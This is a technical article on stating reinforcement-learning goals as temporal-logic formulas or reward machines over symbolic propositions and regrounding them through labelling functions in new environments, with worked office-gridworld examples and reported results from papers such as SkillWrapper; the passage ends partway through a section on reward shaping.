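# Stating Goals in Symbols and Grounding Them Again in New Environments

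## Stating a goal in symbols and tying the symbols to raw state

The designer of an artificial agent can state its goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as the pixel values from a camera or the angles of a robot arm's joints. Alternatively, the designer can state the goal in symbols, such as "has coffee" or "the cup is on the shelf", and separately supply a rule for determining from the inputs whether each symbol is true at a given moment. When the robot gets a new camera or moves to another building, the designer can then keep the symbolic goal and rebuild only the rule.

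### Markov decision processes

Much of the work on such goals belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. The agent's situation is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is a set of states and A a set of actions. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) gives the numerical reward for that step. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. "Markov" means that the next state depends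 only on the present state and action.

The raw state is the data a system has before any interpretation. For the same room, it may be a pair of map coordinates in one system and a photograph in another. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that someone has to program the reward function, r, even for an agent that acts in the physical world. If the programmer assigns numbers directly to raw states, the resulting function usually suits only one environment.

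*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a small example. An agent can choose between two actions. The first takes it through a bad state for one step (a collision with a table, say) and then to the goal. The second takes it safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p traps it in a bad state forever. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal without entering a bad state, so the second action is right for any p below 1, since the first always fails. Now let the goal be worth 1, let each step in a bad state carry a penalty of r, and let the discount factor γ be 0.8. The total penalty for staying in the bad state forever is then r/(1 − 0.8), or 5r, and the second action scores higher only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. With p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 produces the right behaviour. With p = 0.3, the left-hand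 side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. The change in the environment has made the reward function wrong, even though the task is the same.

Littman and colleagues compare the MDP to a program's input, the reward function to the program and the policy to its output, and they want "the same program to work across all possible inputs". They therefore state the task in a variant of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of moments, as "no bad state until the goal". That statement stays correct whatever the value of p. It requires a way to identify the bad states and the goal, which they assume is available.

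### Propositions and the labelling function

A proposition is a statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the office". Let P be a finite set of propositions. A labelling function L takes a raw state and returns the set of propositions that are true in it:

L : S → 2^P

where 2^P stands for the set of all subsets of P. Toro Icarte and colleagues let L read a whole step (s, a, s′) instead of a single state, so that a proposition can also record an event such as digging at a certain spot. For most purposes here the simpler form is enough.

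Grounding is the tie between a symbol and what it stands for, and a labelling function makes that tie computable. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes the labelling function as grounding abstract propositions in the environment, and Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) call it the symbol grounding function in *Neural Reward Machines*. Regrounding means building a new labelling function for a new environment while keeping the symbolic goal the same.

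A standard example in this literature is the office gridworld. As Toro Icarte and colleagues describe it, an agent moves in the four compass directions over a floor plan. It picks up coffee at one kind of location and mail at another, and can deliver both to an office. Decorations stand on some cells, and the agent breaks them if it steps there. The set P has eight members: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked places called A, B, C and D. Each is true when the agent is at the corresponding location. The task is to fetch coffee and bring it to the office without ever stepping on a decoration. In symbols:

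φ = ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U office))

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The agent must avoid the decorations until it reaches the coffee, then keep avoiding them until it reaches the office, where the task ends. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same nesting for a game world in which the agent must visit an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order while avoiding lava. The formula φ contains no coordinates or colours and does not depend on how the agent finds out where it is.

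### One formula, two labelling functions

Suppose first that the agent knows its position. In the version of the office that Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, set out, the floor is a grid of 12 by 9 cells, so there are 108 raw states, each a pair (x, y). The labelling function is a lookup table that a person can write in a few minutes:

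- L_grid(3, 6) = {coffee}
- L_grid(4, 4) = {office}
- L_grid(x, y) = {decoration} for every cell with a decoration on it
- L_grid(x, y) = ∅ for every unmarked cell

with similar lines for the mail and the four marked places.

Now suppose that the coordinates are gone and the agent has only pictures from a camera on the ceiling. Pannacci and colleagues use an office to make this point: an agent with only a video camera has to identify the relevant places in its observations before it can reason about an instruction. Umili and colleagues built such a pair of environments for a game world of their own. In one the raw state is the agent's x and y position, and in the other it is an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. A lookup table over such images is out of the question. The labelling function has to be a computation, for instance a neural network that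 returns a score f_q(x) between 0 and 1 for each proposition q when it receives image x:

L_cam(x) = { q ∈ P : f_q(x) > ½ }

The table below follows a short walk that Parac and colleagues use as an example, with a column added for the camera.

| Moment | Raw state on the grid | Raw state from the camera | True propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 6) | image x₀ | none |
| 1 | (3, 6) | image x₁ | coffee |
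| 2 | (4, 6) | image x₀ again | none |
| 3 | (4, 5) | image x₂ | none |
| 4 | (4, 4) | image x₃ | office |

If L_cam works, both labelling functions produce the last column. Since φ applies only to that column, the walk satisfies φ with either function, and the designer has not changed the formula.

A good L_cam can be harder to get than this suggests. If the camera is on the robot instead of the ceiling, a picture may show the coffee machine from across the room, so a program that recognises coffee machines is not a labelling function for "the agent is at the coffee machine". Two cells may also look exactly alike, and then no function of a single picture can tell them apart. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the example of an autonomous car at a junction. Engineers can specify its behaviour there exactly in temporal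 logic, but the car must judge whether a pedestrian is crossing, or what colour the light is, from cameras and laser sensors that dirt or another vehicle may obstruct. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that practical labelling functions are necessarily noisy.

### The formula and L together make the goal

Reward has to reach the agent as a number attached to what actually happened, which means to a history of raw states. Let h be such a history, s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, and let L*(h) be the sequence of labels L(s₀), …, L(sₜ). Pannacci and colleagues give reward 1 when the labels so far guarantee that φ is satisfied, −1 when they guarantee that it is violated, and 0 otherwise. If V stands for that three-way verdict, the reward function is

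R(h) = V(L*(h))

R is the symbolic goal composed with L. The same holds for a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads propositions and outputs reward. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced them. In the software, the file *rm_environment.py* wraps reward machines around an existing environment, which must supply a function called get_events that returns the propositions that currently hold. The wrapper discards the environment's own reward and passes on only what the machine computes from those propositions.

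This reward depends on what the agent did earlier. An agent at (4, 4) has earned a reward of 1 if it visited the coffee machine on the way and 0 if it did not, but neither its coordinates nor a photograph taken from the ceiling shows whether it did. Methods that use symbolic goals therefore give the agent a record of its progress through the task along with the raw state.

Two systems can therefore share the same φ and pursue different things. Suppose one agent uses the L_grid above and another uses a version that mistakenly assigns {coffee} to the water cooler. The second agent will carry water to the office and collect the full reward, and inspecting φ will not reveal the difference. Li and colleagues describe a mining robot that must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. At one cell that holds pyrite, the robot puts the chance of gold at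 0.6. If it treats any chance of at least one half as gold, it will count its task as half done after digging there and take the pyrite to the depot. In their experiments, the true labels still determine the reward during training, so the error only misleads the robot about its own progress. If a designer used the robot's estimate as L, delivering pyrite from that cell would satisfy the goal.

Two systems with the same formula can have the same goal even if their labelling functions, L and L′, differ. They have the same goal when V returns the same verdict under both functions for every history that can occur. For example, if L′ swaps the marked places A and B, the reward for φ doesn't change, because φ mentions neither.

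A designer can sometimes leave a faulty L alone and adjust the formula to compensate. If L consistently labels coffee as "mail" and mail as "coffee", swapping the two words in φ fixes the problem. But Parac and colleagues state that a formula can work only if the labels preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If two histories deserve different rewards and L turns both into the same sequence of labels, no formula over those labels can separate them. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) gives an example in a small office, where a mistaken estimate of L leaves it ambiguous which states count as "coffee" and which as "office", so no reward machine over those labels can encode the reward for bringing coffee to the office.

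Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object to the manual work that reward machines require, since a person must create a suitable labelling function for each environment and task. Their alternative drops L and lets the machine's transitions test the observation directly, through symbolic formulas. In their evaluation, this gave the same results as existing reward-machine methods. A likely drawback is that the goal now mentions the observation's own variables, so somebody must rewrite it when the sensors change.

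### Three changes a goal may have to survive

Some changes in the world leave both φ and L unchanged. The slippery floor, for example, only requires the agent to learn a new policy. Three other changes affect the grounding, and some are much harder to handle than others.

The easiest to describe is a change of sensors on the same world. The offices and coffee machines stay where they are, and the raw state goes from coordinates to images. Let g be the function that takes each old raw state to the new one, here from a position to the picture that the camera takes there. A correct new labelling function L′ satisfies

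L′(g(s)) = L(s) for every s in S

and such an L′ exists as long as g never sends two states with different labels to the same picture. There is a definite right answer, and the old system can help to find it. A designer who runs both sensors side by side for a day can attach the old labels to the new pictures and train a network on the result.

A second change brings new instances, or new appearances, of familiar kinds of thing. The robot moves to another building, which also has a coffee machine, an office and decorations, but in other places and of other makes. No function g connects the old states to the new ones. L_grid fails, since (3, 6) may now be a broom cupboard. L_cam may carry over if its network recognises the new machine, but if it does not, the agent may get no warning. The labels are now correct if they match what people mean by "coffee machine", which can be vague at the edges,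 as with a vending machine that also sells coffee. Experiments described as transfer do not always test this kind of change. Pannacci and colleagues, for example, test the reverse case, giving their agents a new φ but keeping the old L, with the same difficulty of perception and the same world dynamics.

The third change replaces the agent's model of the world with one that has none of the old kinds of things. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's goal refers to things in its old ontology, or model of the world, and may not be well defined in the new one. In his example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so it has to work out what its goal means before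 it can plan how to achieve it.

In at least the first two cases, a designer can keep the formula φ and change only L. What does the designer gain over writing a new goal for each environment? And since the reward depends on L as much as on φ, what can go wrong in L?

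## Choosing the symbols

Someone has to choose the symbols before a designer can write a goal in them, because a formula can contain only symbols from the vocabulary.

### Propositions, predicates and objects

The simplest vocabulary is a flat list of propositions, like the eight for the office gridworld. A person can write and check such a list quickly, but it works less well when the world contains several things of the same kind.

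Suppose that the office has a red cup and a blue cup, and that the list contains "a cup has coffee in it" and "a cup is in the office". Both propositions are true in all three of these situations:

| Situation | Some cup of coffee is in the office | The red cup is in the office with coffee in it |
|---|---|---|
| Full red cup in the office, empty blue cup at the machine | yes | yes |
| Full blue cup in the office, empty red cup at the machine | yes | no |
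| Full red cup at the machine, empty blue cup in the office | no | no |

No formula over those two propositions can separate the rows. Predicates can, because they record which cup has which property. If x ranges over the cups and ∃x means "there is an x such that", the two goals are to reach a moment at which one of these holds:

- some cup: ∃x (HasCoffee(x) ∧ InOffice(x))
- this cup: HasCoffee(red) ∧ InOffice(red)

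A designer who knows all the cups can turn the predicates into a flat list, with a separate proposition for each cup. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, note that the two forms can express the same things, but the version with predicates may be exponentially shorter. If the robot must fill a cup and later deliver that same cup, the variable x must keep referring to that cup, so a program must recognise the cup across images. First-order reward machines build such variables into the goal.

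After a move to another building, the goal "some cup" requires a test for cups, which may still work there, but "this cup" requires a way to recognise one particular cup. If the red cup stays behind, the symbol "red" has nothing to refer to in the new building.

A designer can also describe the state as a list of objects with attributes. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, call the result an object-oriented MDP. Their main example is Taxi, a standard test in which a taxi on a grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The classes are Taxi, Passenger, Destination and Wall. A passenger has the attributes x, y and in-taxi, and the state is the set of all objects' attribute values. A program computes relations between objects from these values. For example, touchN(o₁, o₂) is true when o₂ is one cell north of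 o₁. Rules apply to whole classes, so a learner that finds that a wall to the north blocks a taxi can apply this to every wall.

Diuk and colleagues compared their object-oriented learner with one that explored in a similar way but described the state by variables such as the taxi's coordinates. Enlarging the grid from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 cells and adding passenger locations raised the number of states from 500 to 7,200, a factor of 14.4. The object-oriented learner then needed 821 steps of experience, up from 529, a factor of 1.55, while the other learner needed 19,866, up from 1,676. Both worlds were deterministic, and the object-oriented learner started with its classes and relations already defined.

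Relational reinforcement learning covers methods that describe states through objects and the relations between them. Diuk and colleagues place their work close to this field, but they start from attributes that the agent can perceive directly and give up some expressive power to keep learning tractable. Rules over classes can be ambiguous in the same way as the two cups. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, "the worker touches a box and a box touches a wall" could describe one box or two, and the wall blocks the push only if it is the same box. Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a deictic representation, which picks out an object by its relation to another, as in "the box that the worker is touching". They report that it lets the learned dynamics transfer to new Taxi and Sokoban tasks without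 further training. "The cup in the robot's gripper" likewise picks out a cup without needing a permanent name for it.

Diuk and colleagues hoped that algorithms would eventually learn the objects and classes as well. Object slots are one attempt at this. A neural network encodes an image as a small set of vectors and is trained to make each vector describe one object. The slots have no names, so someone still has to work out which one represents the cup and which of its numbers are relevant to "has coffee".

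### The adequacy condition

The table of cups is a case of a general requirement. Let W(h) be the reward that the designer wants for a history h, and let L*(h) again be its sequence of labels. The vocabulary is adequate for the goal if, for all histories h and h′ that can occur,

L*(h) = L*(h′) implies W(h) = W(h′)

The vocabulary must include every difference that matters to the goal, but it can leave out other differences. Parac and colleagues place the same requirement on labels.

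In the earlier walk, the robot passes through (4, 6), (3, 6), (4, 6), (4, 5) and (4, 4). In a second walk through the same cells, it hits something at (4, 5) and spills all the coffee. Both walks have the labels none, coffee, none, none, office, so the formula φ gives both a reward of 1, but the designer wants 0 for the second. The labels are all correct, since the robot was at the coffee machine and ended in the office, so more accurate labels would not help. If the raw state consists only of coordinates, it does not record the spill, and the robot needs another sensor to detect it.

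One repair is to add the proposition "full", meaning that the robot is carrying a cup with coffee in it, and to write

φ′ = ¬decoration U (full ∧ office)

This formula is shorter than φ because the full cup is a record of the visit to the coffee machine. But "full" is harder to ground. The robot can tell from its position whether it is at the machine, while to tell whether a cup is full it may need to look inside, which a lid prevents.

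Adequacy also depends on the environment. The eight original propositions are adequate in the old building if nothing ever spills there, because the second walk cannot happen. They are inadequate in a new building with raised door sills, even if the new labelling function makes no mistakes. The designer then has to change the vocabulary and the formula, not just rebuild L. Including extra symbols from the start helps somewhat, but nobody can list everything that might matter in a new environment, and each extra symbol needs its own test.

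Research on state abstraction asks a related question, namely which states a program may treat as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier answers into one scheme, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews its five types. From the strictest to the loosest, they allow two states to merge when the states have:

- the same reward for each action and the same chances of moving to each merged group
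- the same expected return for each action under every policy
- the same expected return for each action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards
- a best action in common, with the same expected return
- a best action in common

The looser conditions preserve what the agent needs to choose an action, which may be less than the designer needs to state the goal. If the office has only one serving of coffee, the robot can no longer earn the reward after a spill, so walking on to the office is as good as any other action. Walking to the office is also the best action with a full cup. The loosest condition therefore allows "full" and "spilt" to merge, even though delivering a full cup should earn a reward of 1 and delivering a spilt one should earn 0. The strictest condition keeps them apart because the rewards differ.

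*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* points out that a person usually has to supply the abstraction. Its algorithm instead looks for state variables that made no difference to optimal behaviour in one domain and leaves them out in other domains with a similar structure. In the one-serving office, such a method could discard the variable that the goal depends on.

Exact conditions are also of little use where no two situations are exactly alike, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies merging states that are only similar. Choosing symbols involves the same compromise. A cup that has lost three drops of coffee is still full for most purposes, but one that has lost half may not be, so the designer has to draw a line and accept small differences on either side of it.

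### Symbols from skills

A robot's skills can also determine the symbols. Konidaris and colleagues assume that the robot already has skills such as "pick up the key". Each skill has a set of raw states in which it can start, a policy and a stopping condition. They define a symbol as a name for a set of raw states, together with a test the robot can run to check whether its current state is in the set. Joining two symbols with "and" gives the intersection of their sets, and joining them with "or" gives the union.

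The opening example is a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock. The task is set in a small grid, in a much larger grid, and in the physical world, where the robot has cameras and motors. If the robot already has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, four true-or-false variables are enough for planning in all three cases: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. These variables stay the same even though the raw state grows enormously from the first case to the last.

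The derivation starts from the question of whether one skill can follow another. Suppose skill 1 always ends in the set E₁, wherever it started, and skill 2 can start anywhere in the set I₂. Then skill 2 can always follow skill 1 if E₁ lies entirely inside I₂. A planner with symbols for these sets can check a plan step by step without consulting the raw state. In the earlier *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, the same three researchers show that the only symbols a high-level planner needs are those for when each action can start and what it brings about. They conclude that nobody has to design the symbols by hand.

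If the outcomes are uncertain, probabilities replace the sets. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017) gives the chance that skill j can run immediately after skill i as

G(i, j) = ∫ Pre(j, s) Eff(i)(s) ds

where Eff(i)(s) is the probability density of ending in state s after skill i, and Pre(j, s) is the probability that skill j can start there. Say that a robot drives to the coffee machine and stops anywhere between 0 and 50 centimetres from it, with equal probability, and that it can press the button from up to 40 centimetres away. Then G = 0.8.

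Many skills end in different places depending on where they began. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) notes that one can often split such a skill into a finite number of separate skills, one for each group of starting states. Konidaris and colleagues also applied their method to a physical robot, which learned its symbols from point clouds, map locations and joint angles. One symbol meant that a cupboard door was open, which the robot needed to tell whether it could take out the bottle inside.

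These symbols are enough to work out which sequences of skills can run, but a goal may depend on something that doesn't affect any skill. For example, if the robot drives equally well with a full cup and an empty one, no precondition for driving distinguishes the two. The learned symbols are also hard to reuse because they refer to the task in which the agent learned them, as *Learning Portable Representations* argues.

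Learned symbols can also be hard to read. In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2022), a robot that moves plates learned symbols such as σ₃ and σ₅. No single symbol gives a plate's position, so a person has to look at combinations of symbols to find it. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) avoids this by having people supply the predicates, such as HandEmpty(robot) and Grasped(robot, stick). The robot then learns skills that lead from one to the other. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns symbols and skills together from demonstrations.

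### Predicate invention in SkillWrapper

A vision-language model, a large pretrained model that answers questions about images in words, can propose predicates with English names. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around one such model, GPT-5. The robot starts with a fixed set of skills and no predicates. GPT-5 suggests sequences of skills to try, some of which should fail. The robot records an image before and after each skill, and whether the skill succeeded.

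The system then looks for pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed, that its vocabulary cannot explain. The current model may predict success for both attempts at a skill, or both attempts may have produced the same change in the symbols. GPT-5 receives the pair and proposes a predicate that would separate the two. This applies the adequacy condition to skills, with success or failure in place of reward. The system keeps the new predicate only if it helps enough to explain all the attempts so far.

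Each predicate has a name, a list of the types of object it takes, and a one-sentence definition. The system uses GPT-5 to judge whether a predicate is true in an image, so the labelling function consists of the pretrained model and the list of definitions. Yang and colleagues prove that once the system has resolved every such pair, its learned model agrees with all the recorded successes and failures. Their proof that the learned model's error shrinks to zero as the robot gathers more experience also assumes that GPT-5 labels every image correctly.

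They tested the system in a simulated kitchen with 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones and 10 that have no solution, for which the right answer is an empty plan. The figures are average percentages of correct results.

| Source of the symbols | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates and action rules by a human expert | 81.0 | 58.1 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper | 74.0 | 40.0 | 100 |
| The simulator's eight built-in predicates | 79.0 | 22.0 | 42.0 |
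| GPT-5, inventing predicates in batches from all the images | 23.3 | 1.7 | 63.3 |

The planner in the third row used the built-in predicates and read the simulator's true state, so it made no perception errors. But it had no predicate meaning that nothing lies on top of an object, so it often planned to pull objects out from the bottom of a stack. The built-in predicates describe every state of the simulator unambiguously. The problem was probably that the information about what lay on top of an object was spread over statements about other objects, and a precondition built from a simple list of predicates could not combine them.

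Having too many symbols also causes problems. When GPT-5 invented predicates in batches, it kept adding them whether or not they were needed, and the learned action rules ended up with many irrelevant preconditions. SkillWrapper had a milder form of the same problem. In one case, a single unnecessary predicate, on_cutting_board, split the recorded attempts into groups too small for the system to rule out accidental preconditions.

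Yang and colleagues then checked by hand how well GPT-5 read the predicates on two physical robots. They counted a predicate as correct for an image only if GPT-5 judged it correctly for every object it could apply to. On a two-armed robot with 12 predicates, the average accuracy was 98.5%. The weakest predicate was "coated", meaning that there is peanut butter on the knife, at 88.3%, and it caused most of that robot's planning failures. On a single-armed Franka robot with six predicates, the average was 86.7%:

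| Predicate (Franka robot) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| gripper_empty | 60.0% |
| holding | 60.0% |
| mug_full | 100% |
| plate_top_unoccupied | 100% |
| stacked_on | 100% |
| plate_is_dirty | 100% |

The Franka's labels were less reliable than the average suggests. A planner needs all the predicates to be right at once, and that happened in at most 60% of the images. The two weak predicates caused all of this robot's planning failures. They were almost always wrong together, and the researchers traced the errors to one sponge, possibly because its colour was too close to the background. They note that even one wrong truth value can make planning fail. For example, if GPT-5 labels an empty gripper as full, the precondition for picking something up appears false, and the planner discards plans that would have worked.

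They also replaced the objects with others of the same kind, using five images for each robot. GPT-5 read every predicate correctly for the two-armed robot, but its accuracy on "stacked_on" fell to 73.3% for the Franka. It sometimes mistook a small plate for a saucer, and so didn't count the teapot as standing on a plate.

### Hand-chosen and invented symbols

A person who chooses the symbols for a goal knows what they are supposed to mean, and other people can check the formula. But that person can easily overlook something the skills depend on, as happened with the missing predicate in the kitchen. A system that invents its own symbols is more likely to capture these dependencies, because it creates the symbols in response to failures.

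SkillWrapper's English names make its symbols much easier to read than σ₃, but a symbol's definition can differ from what its name suggests. The human expert defined "cooked" as cooked and ready to eat. SkillWrapper's "cooked" refers to a browned surface or grill marks, so it is true of a patty that is brown outside and raw inside. A designer who uses "cooked" in a goal after reading only the name is therefore asking for browning. Similarly, the expert's predicate for a filled container is true if the container holds anything, whereas "mug_full" is true only if the contents reach the rim. Such differences are to be expected, because the instructions to GPT-5 require predicates that can be judged from the image alone.

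On the Franka, SkillWrapper solved 76.7% of the problems in its training environments with the predicates it invented, against 66.7% with the expert's predicates. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret predicates better when it has worded them itself. The evidence is weak, because there were three runs and each figure had a spread of 9.4 points. In the simulated kitchen, the expert's predicates did better.

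A designer can choose the goal's symbols by hand and let the system invent the rest. SkillWrapper instead takes the goal as an image and converts it into the predicates that are true in that image. Suppose the image shows an unbroken vase in the corner, and no skill has ever succeeded or failed because of the vase. Nothing then leads the system to invent a predicate for the vase, so a plan that breaks it can still satisfy the goal.

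## Writing the goal as a temporal-logic formula or a reward machine

A goal such as "fetch the coffee without breaking anything" applies to a whole sequence of events, so a designer who has chosen the symbols still needs a notation for sequences. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the acceptable sequences with a formula. A reward machine describes them with a finite-state machine, or automaton, that reads one label at a time.

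### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for checking that computer systems behave as intended. Its formulas follow the grammar

φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where a is any proposition and X means "at the next moment". Let w₀, w₁, w₂, … be an endless sequence of labels. Then:

- a holds at moment i if a is in wᵢ
- ¬α holds at i if α does not
- α ∧ β holds at i if both α and β do
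- X α holds at i if α holds at i + 1
- α U β holds at i if β holds at some moment j ≥ i, and α holds at every moment from i to j − 1

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula holds at moment 0. F α ("eventually α") is a common abbreviation for true U α, and G α ("always α") for ¬F ¬α. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three standard control tasks in this notation. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to a goal is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up.

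With d for decoration, c for coffee and o for office, the office task is

φ = ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o))

A robot that stands still forever breaks nothing, but it violates φ, because α U β is false if β never comes true.

### Progression through four labels

An agent in the middle of a task needs to know what remains to be done. Progression rewrites the formula after each label so that it states only that. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, credit the method to Bacchus and Kabanza. The main rule follows from the meaning of "until": α U β holds now if β holds now, or if α holds now and α U β holds from the next moment on. To progress α U β through a label, one therefore progresses α and β and forms

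β′ ∨ (α′ ∧ (α U β))

where α′ and β′ are the results and ∨ means "or". A proposition progresses to "true" if it is in the label and to "false" if not.

Let ψ stand for ¬d U o, so that φ is ¬d U (c ∧ ψ). The labels ∅, {c}, ∅, {o} change the formula as follows.

1. After ∅, the part c ∧ ψ becomes false because there is no coffee yet. The part ¬d becomes true, so φ remains.
2. After {c}, the part c ∧ ψ becomes ψ, and the rule gives ψ ∨ φ. Any sequence that satisfies φ also reaches the office without meeting a decoration, so it satisfies ψ too, and the result simplifies to ψ.
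3. After ∅, the office is still to come and ψ remains.
4. After {o}, the formula becomes true and the task is complete.

If the label {d} turns up at any point before the office, the formula becomes false and no later label can repair it.

Brindise and colleagues object that tracking only a single formula for what remains to be done hides how the agent met the goal. For example, an agent may have to collect two keys in either order, written F keyA ∧ F keyB. Once it has both, the remaining formula is "true" whichever key came first. That is enough to assign the reward, but it doesn't show the order. They instead record whether each part of the formula is true, false or still open at each time step, so the two orders leave different records.

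### The office task as a reward machine

The office example has only four possible formulas: φ, ψ, true and false. The designer can build an automaton by making each formula a state and recording where each label leads from each state. Adding rewards to the transitions makes it a reward machine. This construction can take a lot of computation for long formulas, which Brindise and colleagues give as one reason practical examples tend to be simple.

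In the simple form that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, with the letters changed here to avoid a clash with U and F, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨K, u₀, T, δ, ρ⟩. K is a finite set of states, u₀ is the starting state, and T is a set of terminal states. The function δ : K × 2^P → K ∪ T gives the next state for each state and label, and ρ : K × 2^P → ℝ gives the reward. For the office:

| State | Label contains | Next state | Reward |
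|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | d | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | c but not d | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither c nor d | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee fetched) | d | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | o but not d | done | 1 |
| u₁ | neither o nor d | u₁ | 0 |

The labels ∅, {c}, ∅, {o} take the machine from u₀ to u₀, u₁, u₁ and done, with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1. If each label is the outcome of one action and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 0.9³ = 0.729. A detour that adds two steps lowers the return to 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. The longer path also satisfies φ, so discounting adds a preference for speed that the formula doesn't contain.

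Another small difference is that the formula forbids decorations only before the robot reaches the office, whereas the machine also forbids one in the office itself. No cell in the original floor plan has two marks, so the two always give the same result there. In a new building with a vase on the office floor, the same delivery could satisfy the formula but fail under the machine.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a more general machine, in which each state outputs a whole reward function over raw steps (s, a, s′). They use it to penalize a simulated running robot for applying large forces to its joints. This penalty refers to the raw actions, so a designer would have to revise it for a robot with different joints.

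### Making the reward depend only on the present

The agent should earn a reward for stepping into the office only if it has already visited the coffee machine, so no function r(s, a, s′) can give the right reward.

The machine's state supplies the missing information, because the step gives a reward of 1 in u₁ and 0 in u₀. Once u is part of the state, the reward depends only on the current step, so it is Markovian over pairs (s, u). The chance of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the machine's next state for the label of that step, and 0 otherwise. The grid with 108 cells has 216 pairs in which the task is still running, and any standard learning method can work on them. This relies on correct labels, because one misread label can leave the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the task.

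### Learning from machine states the agent was not in

Q-learning is a standard method that keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state, here q(s, u, a). After a step with reward r, it moves the estimate toward

r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Suppose that the robot wanders into the office without coffee. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for u₀ and learns that this step earned nothing. But anyone who can read the machine's table can work out what the same step would have earned in u₁, namely a reward of 1.

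Toro Icarte and colleagues use this idea in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines. After every action, the agent updates its estimates for all the machine's states, so the robot can learn the way to the office before it has found the coffee. They prove that Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof works because the machine's state doesn't affect how the environment changes, so an imagined experience has the same chance of occurring as a real one.

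In their office experiment, with four tasks and 60 independent runs, this method learned to solve all the tasks optimally and learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning on the pairs. A hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each transition of the reward machine, was faster at first but settled on worse solutions. Its policy for fetching coffee always went to the nearest coffee machine, even when using another one would have made the whole trip shorter.

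The simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible within 1,000 steps. It completed about nine laps with the counterfactual method and about six with the hierarchical one. The underlying learning algorithm on its own was no better than random after 30 million steps, or more than three days of computation. In a second task, the robot had to pass a chain of points and received the main reward only at the last. The hierarchical method did best on this task. Imagined experiences helped little because they rarely contained the reward either. They also take more computing time, since each step requires an update for every state of the machine.

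### Reward shaping from the machine

An agent that receives its only reward at the end of a task may take a long time to find it. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards. An earlier result by Ng and colleagues shows that the optimal policies stay the same if the addition has the form

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

for some function Φ. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone. They treat it as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose the labels, find the best return v from each state, and set Φ = −v. With γ = 0.9, v is 1 in u₁ and 0.9 in u₀, so Φ(u₁) = −1 and Φ(u₀) = −0.9. Terminal states have Φ = 0.

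| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| stay in u₀ | 0 | 0.09 |
| u₀ to u₁ | 0 | 0 |
| stay in u₁ | 0 | 0.1 |
| u₁ to done | 1 | 2 |
| u₀ to failed | 0 | 0.9 |
| u₁ to failed | 0 | 1 |

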